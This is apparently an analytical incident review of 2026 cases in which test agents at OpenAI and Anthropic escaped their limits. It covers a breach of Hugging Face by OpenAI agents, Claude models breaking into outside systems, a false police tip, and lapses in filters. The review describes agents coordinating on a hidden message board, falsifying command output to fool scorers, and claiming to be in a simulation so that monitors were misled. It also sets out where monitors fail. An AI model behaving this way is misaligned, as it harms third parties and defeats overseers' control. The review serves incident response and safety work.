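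OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 gives dates for the whole response and clock times for much of it. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research separately studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### The delay after each warning

For each signal, the table gives the time until agents are first known to have obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers (04:38 UTC on 11 July) and the time until OpenAI began stopping the test runs (17:37 UTC on 19 July).

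| Signal | Response | Until the breach | Until staff began stopping runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees disallowed internet access | None reported | 46 days | 54 days |
| 27 June: staff trace a security alert to the evaluation | On-call staff advise that it need not stop | 14 days | 22 days |
| 5 July: staff find that agents have taken over an internal service | Service taken offline and rebuilt, testing resumed on 7 July | 6 days | 14 days |
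| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks whether its own data is affected | Already over | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: new security alert | Investigation, then shutdown of the runs | Already over | 5 hours 34 minutes |

By the definitions used for Brindle, OpenAI detected the disallowed access at about the time it began, but then took more than seven weeks to contain the problem. Measuring from the alert on 19 July would give a containment time of hours and leave out the triage failures.

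The delays do not show how much harm staff could have prevented. Anyone who knows about the intrusion will find the earlier clues more obvious than they were. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should" have. Which word is fair depends on what each responder knew at the time.

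### What the responders knew

#### The sighting in late May

The team that noticed the disallowed internet access also saw an agent using an improvised message board, which agents had created by leaving notes for one another in a shared service meant to supply software packages. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from this, and web traffic alone was not suspicious because some training runs were allowed to use the internet. But the team knew that this access was disallowed, which justified a report even if it did not justify stopping the work.

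OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone else, though it did have a written procedure for reporting possible incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan under which employees can raise a possible incident, and staff then judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams. But the framework mainly covers released models and only some internal ones, so someone watching a research model in training might reasonably have wondered whether the framework applied.

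#### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. One likely explanation is that the hacking came from a test of hacking ability and the responders had ruled out an outside attacker. They also did not yet know how serious the compromise was. Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the evening before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July.

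Even without that knowledge, the advice looks wrong. The evaluation's purpose explained why agents were attacking something, but it did not permit them to use a shared service to move through the network. A responder could have asked whether anyone had approved that activity without having to predict what the agents would do next.

Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because after staff closed the known hole in early July, agents found another within days. But stopping it would have given staff eight more days to find the compromise and made it harder to keep the matter within the on-call team.

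#### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared service. Staff opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC the next day after finding signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online within five and a half hours, by 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild removed the message board from the running service, but the preserved storage still held a record of it for investigators.

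The work was competent but based on an incomplete description of the problem. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had known about the board for eight days, and another team had known for about 40 days.

A leader who knew only about the security hole could sensibly patch it and resume testing, but one who also knew that agents were sharing ways around their limits would have had to ask whether the agents would look for another hole. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. If the team had kept a watch period like the one Microsoft uses after a fix, and checked the rebuilt service for outside connections, it might have noticed the new access within a day.

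#### Hugging Face's disclosure

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

After the announcement, OpenAI's leaders could have asked Hugging Face whether any of the traffic had come from OpenAI. Only 11 days earlier, OpenAI staff had found agents in control of an internal service. It would be unfair to expect the leaders to identify the culprit from the announcement alone, since many organisations run capable agents and they believed they had fixed the hole. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face's records contained the address of that internal service. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had already found the address by 17 July, so it is unclear whether asking then would have saved those three days.

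#### Warnings that reached executives

The sightings in May and June did not reach the leaders who needed them, but a separate warning did reach top executives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent months before the incident. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so models could be released on time. The employees were concerned that the newest models were not being properly monitored during tests, according to the extract in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. They said the company took no extra security measures in response.

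Requiring the executives to record their decision, the reason for it and a date to review it might have helped. The sighting in May would then have given someone grounds to reopen the question. A faster reporting channel would not have helped, because the people with authority had already heard these employees.

### Containment from 19 to 29 July

The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned unusual activity linked to the shared service, and nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face. Before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A team whose monitoring credentials have been exposed has to check the tool by some other means before treating an absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong.

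In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. Agents had also been keeping files in an account on another company's platform. Responders preserved copies of these files while removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials in the copies. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response, so the companies were probably investigating the same incident.

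The responders saved the files before removing them, which produced the crucial link within a day. If they had just deleted the files, they might have closed the incident as an internal matter.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running anywhere. It also cut off most of the research environment's network access. It announced its involvement on 21 July and acknowledged that the new controls would slow its research (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement led Anthropic to search its own transcripts for similar behaviour.

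Withdrawing the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind most of the activity. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and the models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff shut down a checkpoint from the family that they had missed, which had been handling little traffic.

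Companies need only two employees to rehearse this part. One lists every running copy of a chosen model, and the other searches the servers for copies without seeing the list. Any copy that appears only in the search would have kept running in a real shutdown.

### The rules written afterwards

OpenAI's main change was to how it monitors the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Another model checks this text and the agent's actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. According to the summary, OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training based on rewards).

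When a monitor flags concerning activity, the system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

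On 27 June, on-call staff considered whether to stop the evaluation and, without clear evidence of harm, let it continue. Under the new pause rule, they must pause an evaluation unless they have clear evidence that the alert is false.

If the rule had covered the alert on 19 July, a pause would have been due by 13:03, assuming the page took the full 30 minutes to go out and the investigation took another 30. That was 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. Staff would still have had to identify the right runs and stop them promptly. In August, OpenAI was still developing the software to halt every evaluation of a given type.

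OpenAI's published wording applies the 30-minute limit to alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, but the alerts on 27 June and 19 July both came from a security tool. The wording also does not define "false positive". The on-call staff in June could honestly have called their alert a false positive, since they had looked for an attacker and found an evaluation. A safer definition would cover only alerts about activity that did not happen or that someone with authority had approved in advance.

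#### Severity triggers

OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. Its examples are attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. Responders had evidence of the first two on 27 June. With such a list, they would have had to escalate even if they thought the agents were harmless.

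The list should also prevent staff from dismissing an incident because it belongs to another category. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models pursuing misaligned strategies. In May, OpenAI had separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity. A security responder may be relieved to learn that the "attacker" is a model under test, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, would probably find that the most worrying fact in the log.

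Any list written after an incident will fit that incident well, but OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different. The list therefore needs an entry for unexpected behaviour. For example, it could require staff to escalate any repeated behaviour that the evaluation's owner neither expected nor approved.

#### Teams and decision rights

OpenAI also promises to name the teams that must join each response and to clarify who decides whether to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify affected parties or approve a restart. It has not published names or roles for these decisions.

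The incident shows why a specific person should be responsible for a restart, as for a shutdown. On-call staff "advised" that the June run could continue, but OpenAI does not say who accepted that advice, who approved the restart on 7 July, or what evidence the approver saw. Anyone approving a restart should have to read every earlier alert about the same system. In July, the approver would then have seen the responders' findings of 27 June, including the message board.

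A list of teams also goes out of date. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. The governance framework from May still gave the Head of Preparedness a role in updating the framework. After any reorganisation, someone should call every contact in the plan and ask what they would do if paged. If a contact thinks the job now belongs to another team, the plan has a fault.

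### The cost of false alarms

A rule that makes staff pause when in doubt is practical only if false alarms are rare or each pause disrupts little work. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the rule will interrupt research.

A hypothetical example shows why the false alarm rate matters. A company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, of which one in a million is dangerous, and its monitor catches every dangerous task. If the monitor also raises a severe alert on one harmless task in 10,000, responders receive ten false alarms a day and one real alert every ten days, or about 100 false alarms for each real incident. If each alert occupies three people for half an hour, false alarms take up 15 hours of staff time a day. If responders clear eight of the ten in time, they also pause two harmless experiments a day.

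Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave one false page a day, or about ten false pages for each real one. The company could also raise the threshold for paging, but it might then miss real incidents.

Pausing experiments would probably disrupt OpenAI's work less than the intrusion did. The newsletter thezvi reported that training of OpenAI's next model, Astra, stopped for two weeks after the intrusion, and a larger training run was still on hold in late August. Two weeks equals 168 two-hour pauses, most of which would affect a single experiment rather than the company's next flagship model. This comparison leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, so it understates the case for pausing.

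The effect on the responders is more worrying, because somebody who has dismissed 99 false alarms may only glance at the hundredth alert. Reviewers at Anthropic had already dismissed correct warnings as false during training. To measure this effect, the company can add a test alert to the real ones each week and record whether responders investigate it properly. If they start to dismiss the test alerts, the monitor is producing more alerts than they can handle.

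Monitoring also uses computing power that could otherwise train models. In a statement thezvi quotes, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports stronger monitoring throughout development. Neither source gives a figure, so the amount of computing power that monitoring uses is as hard to judge as the false-alarm rate.

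### Whether the new monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often described openly what they were doing and had regained internet access about 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors at the time but had not applied them to these evaluations, and doing so would have been an improvement.

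The claim is still weaker than a successful test. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, but it does not say how much the deployed version benefited from that work. A monitor adjusted to recognise a known incident will naturally do well on it. It may do worse on agents that misbehave in other ways or reveal less in their reasoning.

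OpenAI could test this by freezing the monitor and asking people who did not build it to stage new kinds of rule-breaking in a harmless setting. The monitor would have to catch 59 out of 59 staged cases to show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 95 percent of such cases. Running the same frozen version on a month of ordinary work would give the false-alarm rate. The testers should also plant a case in every type of workload, including obscure research runs, to find any where the monitor is not installed.

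Even a perfect monitor would have solved only part of the problem. Staff had already received an alert 14 days before the breach and traced it to the right evaluation. Another alert one day before the breach would have prevented the intrusion only if the people who received it had stopped the agents.

### A triage exercise based on the 27 June alert

An AI developer can find out by giving its staff a similar alert in an exercise. Most of them will have heard of the Hugging Face incident, so the exercise controllers need to change the details. In this version, agents are taking an approved test in which they try to break into a dummy payroll system. They have started leaving notes for one another in a shared calendar.

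The players are an on-call security responder, an alignment researcher, the owner of the test, an incident lead who may pause any run without permission, and a manager who approves restarts. The controllers start a harmless dummy job on a research server and page the responder at an unannounced time. The players must actually stop the job.

| Minute | Inject | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A page reports unusual network activity from a research server | The responder answers and opens a log |
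| 8 | Records trace the activity to the payroll test | The responder checks whether the test's approval covers that server, and finds that it does not |
| 12 | A record shows two agents exchanging notes in the calendar | The responder calls the alignment researcher and the incident lead |
| 18 | The test's owner says that hacking is the whole point, and that a pause will delay a launch by a day | The lead records the objection and keeps the deadline |
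| 30 | The deadline arrives | The dummy job has stopped |
| 45 | An engineer reports that the hole is closed and asks to restart | The manager refuses until someone explains the notes and how the agents might get out again |

The controllers also don't tell the players that a month earlier, a colleague on another team saw an agent from the same family reach the internet without permission. The players learn this only if they search old alerts or ask other teams. This part tests for the failure of 5 July, when one group had information that another needed.

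A team could pass by pausing everything, so the controllers also prepare a decoy. The decoy starts with the same page and records, but the written approval for the test names both the server and the calendar. The responder should find the approval within 30 minutes, note it in the log and let the job run.

To pass the real version, the team must meet all of these conditions:

- The dummy job stops within 30 minutes of the page. An order to stop it does not count.
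- The alignment researcher joins before the lead decides.
- Someone copies the logs and the calendar before anyone clears them.
- The manager hears about both the notes and the earlier sighting before ruling on the restart.

The controllers run three real versions and three decoys in random order, on different days and with different details. A team that guessed each time whether to pause would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six decisions right.

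If a responder lets a real version continue, the controllers should send the first 18 minutes of injects to five colleagues who don't know the outcome and ask what they would do. If four of them would also let it continue, the company needs to rewrite the rule, because retraining the responder will achieve little.

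## Anthropic's searches of stored transcripts, July to October 2026

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Some had, and by Anthropic's account neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had known that the models could reach the internet. Anthropic could discover this months later because it had kept the transcripts, which record what each model read, wrote and did with its tools.

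Anthropic staff began the review on Thursday 23 July, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). That day they found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations before they knew what it had done there. By Friday they had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model being tested on hacking had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. On Monday Anthropic began notifying those organisations and its partner, Irregular. It published its account on 30 July.

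Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest of these incidents, which dates from April, and then less than a day to stop the evaluations. The weekend delay in notifying the victims is harder to defend, because Claude had obtained login credentials that they needed to replace. With a list of contacts and someone on duty to call them, Anthropic could have started notifying them on Friday.

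The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. In one incident, an outside service's security software had removed a harmful file about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but this apparently did not lead anyone to Anthropic. A company that relied on complaints might never have learned of these incidents.

How long a company keeps transcripts determines which incidents it can still find. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it would have started the review with none from before 24 April. Privacy is a weaker reason to delete these transcripts than it is at Brindle, because the evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. But a transcript of a break-in may contain data the model took from the victim, so the company needs to restrict who can read it.

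### A search in two stages

The July review relied on an "agentic" search, in which an AI agent decides what to look for and where. Anthropic chose this method so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. A company that deletes transcripts after six months would have lost the record of it.

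Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those in the second stage.

Matching text in the first stage takes far less computing power than having Claude read transcripts. The first stage cut Claude's reading by a factor of about 52, if the selected transcripts were of average length. It also leaves staff fewer false flags to check. If Claude wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 10,000, staff have 920 to check after a two-stage search, compared with 48,100 if Claude reads everything.

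Anthropic's search did not cover every case. It included all transcripts from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, but only those from "many" of its evaluations outside cybersecurity.

The first stage can miss a case if a program written by Claude contacts a server without printing the server's address, or if a tool cuts off long output before the relevant line. It would also reject incidents that do not involve the internet, such as damage to an internal system. Reading a random sample of the about 472 million rejected transcripts would hardly help, because staff would have to read 122 million of them and find no real cases to be 95 percent confident that fewer than ten had been missed.

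In the second stage, Claude may accept another model's mistaken account of what it was doing. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. The two-stage search found the incident, but staff already knew about it by then and could check for it.

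A reviewer that sees only actions and results might be harder to mislead. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

Suppose the search covers 95 percent of real cases, the first stage keeps 95 percent of those, and the second recognises 90 percent of what it reads. Overall, the search would find 81 percent of real cases, so if it found four, it would probably have missed about one. Anthropic's search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is reliable, because a search that catches only 47 percent of cases would still find all four about one time in 20.

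### Reading the same transcripts again

Keeping the transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

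Part of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the model's input. In July, Anthropic had found it somewhat reassuring that an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran that model, it usually continued the attack.

A transcript records only one of the things a model might have done, so a postmortem based on it can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Resampling the model's response requires the exact model as well as the transcript, so a company should save the weights of any model involved in an incident, including research versions that it would normally delete.

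### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, five days before the review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes the police as angry that the company had not informed them for months.

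Anthropic took 81 days to tell Philadelphia police that Claude had sent them a false homicide tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. If so, detection took at least 62 of those days, and the company knew about the tip for at most 19 days before telling the police. Faster detection would have shortened the delay most, but 19 days would still be a long time to withhold a correction from a murder investigation.

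The tip does not appear to have diverted police resources. It was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The company said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Some of the cases involved federal, state or local government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the disclosure led the administration to require reports from AI companies.

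If Mitchell's date is right, the tip went unnoticed in the search of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had completed by 9 September. Either the search did not cover the transcript, or one of its stages missed it or treated it as minor. A reviewer looking for break-ins could easily overlook a polite web form submission. When a company learns of a new kind of incident, it therefore needs to search its old transcripts again for incidents of that kind.

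The police could hardly have told Anthropic about the tip, because nothing in its wording linked it to an AI company. A developer could add a label and an emergency contact address to every web request its test agents send. The software that connects the model to the web should add them, because a model that ignores other limits may leave them out. A website's owner could then report a problem the same day, if someone at the developer answers.

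### Eleven months without filters

Another late discovery concerned the filters that normally stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 Risk Report, these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

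A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filter's blocking and its logging. The filter's log therefore showed nothing wrong, and staff could find out what had happened only by reading the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 62 from other work, and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read all 62 transcripts from other work and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

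The red-teaming group is the weak point in the searches. The Risk Report acknowledges that one of the contractors' employers could probably have hired a malicious person, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like assigned work. A review of 30 of the group's 378 transcripts found no misuse, which is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 34 cases in the whole group. At ten minutes each, staff could have read the other 348 in 58 hours. They would also have needed to compare the requests with the assigned tasks, since the wording alone might not reveal the purpose.

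Anthropic's February Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, the company said there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

The Next Web also describes a separate incident in which an outside tip led to a much faster response. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors were using its models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, but the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

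### Whether Anthropic would have noticed

US Representative Greg Casar argued that Anthropic's own systems might never have caught the incidents it disclosed in July. In a 2 September letter to the company's chief executive, Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic's review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. An earlier reply from Anthropic had not answered these questions.

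Anthropic had described its monitoring two days before the letter. It monitored its internal coding agents, automatically reviewed changes to infrastructure code, and put extra controls on the most autonomous internal agents. It also watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most evaluations it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It said this work had missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies.

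The three incidents disclosed in July involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a small random sample would probably have missed them. A 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a 10 percent sample about a 47 percent chance. For a 95 percent chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39 percent of the runs, even with a reviewer that recognised every incident.

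Casar's criticism therefore seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had before the review. Someone might eventually have found the incidents by chance, as staff did with the missed set in August, but no regular process was likely to find them.

Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the incidents and reports that the live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch such behaviour. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, and the filters built into some of Anthropic's products would have blocked two.

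Casar objected that outsiders could not test an earlier claim about such safeguards without the logs. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least try their own monitors on that case.

### Changes from August to October

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. During the pause it built a live monitor that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm ends only one test run, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them than a company whose monitor might cut off customers.

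The company also paused higher-risk training for several weeks and added a similar monitor to that training, modified so that the model would not be encouraged to evade it. A review of recent internal evaluations found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now, by default, use test environments without internet access, and should confirm the lack of access before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that each task has a solution, because agents often look for workarounds when a task is impossible. Every prompt must state what is off limits as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that the model has no access may turn out to be false, as it did in all four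 incidents.

During the test, a monitor given these limits must end the exercise and alert a person if the model exceeds them. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally. The published list sets no deadline for testers to tell Anthropic or an affected organisation about an incident. Adding one would let Anthropic rehearse the notification with a seeded report.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects other people's websites but makes some tests less realistic. Before restoring access, staff should have a test program attempt a forbidden connection to a server they own. The attempt should fail, end the run and alert someone.

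### Planting known cases in the archive

A developer can measure how much an archive search misses by planting invented transcripts and counting how many the search finds. People who did not build the search write these transcripts and add them to a separate copy of the archive, because adding them to the original would contaminate the evidence. A controller keeps a list of the planted transcripts.

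The controller spreads the cases across teams, dates and storage locations, including a project nobody has opened for months. The searchers decide what to search, as they would in a real review. The table gives invented results for 100 planted cases, 25 of each kind.

| Planted case | Included in the search | Kept by the first stage | Flagged by the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, and the model writes that the target is real | 24 | 24 | 23 |
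| Break-in, and the model writes that it is in a simulation | 24 | 24 | 13 |
| Break-in by a program that prints no web address | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| False report sent through a web form | 23 | 23 | 6 |

The search recovered 45 of the 100 cases, and the missed cases need different repairs. Five were never in the search, so engineers need to find out which storage locations are missing from the list. The first stage dropped 21 of the programs that printed no address, and searching the network logs as well might recover them. The second stage missed 11 simulation cases, which it might catch if the model's reasoning were hidden from the reviewer. To find the false reports, engineers probably need to ask the reviewer about any unauthorised contact with outsiders, since its instructions mention only break-ins.

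To measure false alarms, the controller also plants 100 harmless lookalikes, such as a model visiting a website that its instructions allow. The timer runs from the search request until a person confirms each planted case, because a flag doesn't help anyone while it waits in a queue.

A recovery rate also helps staff interpret a real search that finds nothing. At 45 percent, a search would miss all of three real cases about one time in six, so staff should not treat an empty result as proof that there were no incidents. The estimate applies only to incidents like the planted ones, and the company should plant new kinds as it learns of them.

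### Testing the filters on every route

A company can check that its filters are running by sending a test case through every route people use to reach the model. Suppose Brindle has a filter that blocks instructions for opening a microwave. Each night, a script sends the chatbot a request that the filter should block, then a harmless question about cleaning the oven that the chatbot should answer.

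The script keeps its own list of what it sent, because a setting like the one at Anthropic can turn off the log along with the filter. For each request, the script checks whether the filter blocked the answer and recorded it, and whether the record reached the person who reviews such cases. The table gives invented results for one night.

| Route | Blocked | Logged | Reached a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
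| Website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Phone app | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repair technicians' tool | No, exempt | Yes | Yes |
| Contractors' rating platform | No | No | No |

Customers using the phone app are safe, but nobody at Brindle would learn that one of them keeps asking how to open a microwave. The technicians' exemption is deliberate and still leaves a record, though it should have a named owner and an end date. The contractors' platform has the same fault Anthropic had, and Brindle found it within a day.

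Testing each route with only its default settings is not enough, because just one combination of route and settings might disable the filter. If Brindle has four routes and five on/off settings, there are 128 combinations, which a script can easily try every night on test accounts.

The company may also have routes that nobody has listed. Engineers can look for them by comparing the number of answers the model gave with the number the filter checked. If the model gave 50,000 answers on Monday and the filter checked 46,000, engineers need to account for the other 4,000. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, this gap would have grown to 133 million.

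An alert for unusually long periods without flags would provide another check. Sonnet 5's 1,197 flags averaged about 25 a week over the eleven months. Red-teaming probably came in bursts, so some quiet weeks would have been normal, but a month without flags should have prompted someone to send the filter a test case.

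## Outside investigators, courts and the records they need

Anthropic's staff overlooked a set of transcripts when they searched their own archive. Searching is harder for outsiders, who depend on the company to tell them which records exist. In August 2026, three outside researchers used OpenAI's records to reconstruct how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a lawsuit, newspapers have argued with OpenAI since January 2025 over which ChatGPT conversations it must keep.

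### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three visits to OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August, totalling six days. Two of the researchers came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set a period starting on 26 June, but almost all the material came from 7 to 13 July. The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

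The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours. The team had AI agents do most of the reading.

OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts was far from complete. To check it, the team picked messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that had written them. The team could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on more messages and estimated that the selection held roughly 30 percent of the activity.

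OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them, and another six to an agent in the set. Wijk and colleagues conclude that these agents produced "well over" 95 percent of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is slightly too small to support that, since 99 successes are compatible with a true share of about 95 percent. The set was still clearly much better than the first.

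The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The team looked for points where the exact time appeared in a transcript, for instance because an agent had run a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times around them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A company could spare investigators this work by recording the time of every action.

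### What the transcripts added

The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions and concluded that the agents wanted to steal test solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they wrongly believed it would disqualify answers they had obtained by cheating.

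The right repair depends on why the agents acted. A developer that thinks its agents were trying to get the answers might just store the answers more securely, which would not have stopped these agents.

About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. The team also searched for agents that had tried to warn a person. It found none, though between three and six had considered it. A company therefore cannot count on its agents to report one another, even when many recognise that their actions are wrong.

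### Records that a model can alter

In at least 96 transcripts (just over 7 percent), agents falsified the results of some of their commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" apparently printed another word. The agents were practising ways to fool the scoring software, which they expected to read their transcripts. Every case the team found was small and obvious, but a skilful falsification would look like an ordinary result, so the true share could be higher.

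The researchers learned of the falsified results only on their third visit, because their first search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had not invited the team back, the report would probably have treated the transcripts as accurate.

Backups solve only part of this problem. If a model alters a record after the software has saved it, an earlier copy will reveal the change, but if the model gets a false result into the original record, every copy will contain it. The company then needs a second record from a system the model cannot reach. For example, if Brindle's chatbot makes its transcript falsely show that it cancelled a refund, the payment provider's log will still show that the money went out.

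Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages but no successful ones, and they think major changes are unlikely. They could have checked this properly if OpenAI had sent a copy every night to storage the agents could not reach.

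### Who set the terms

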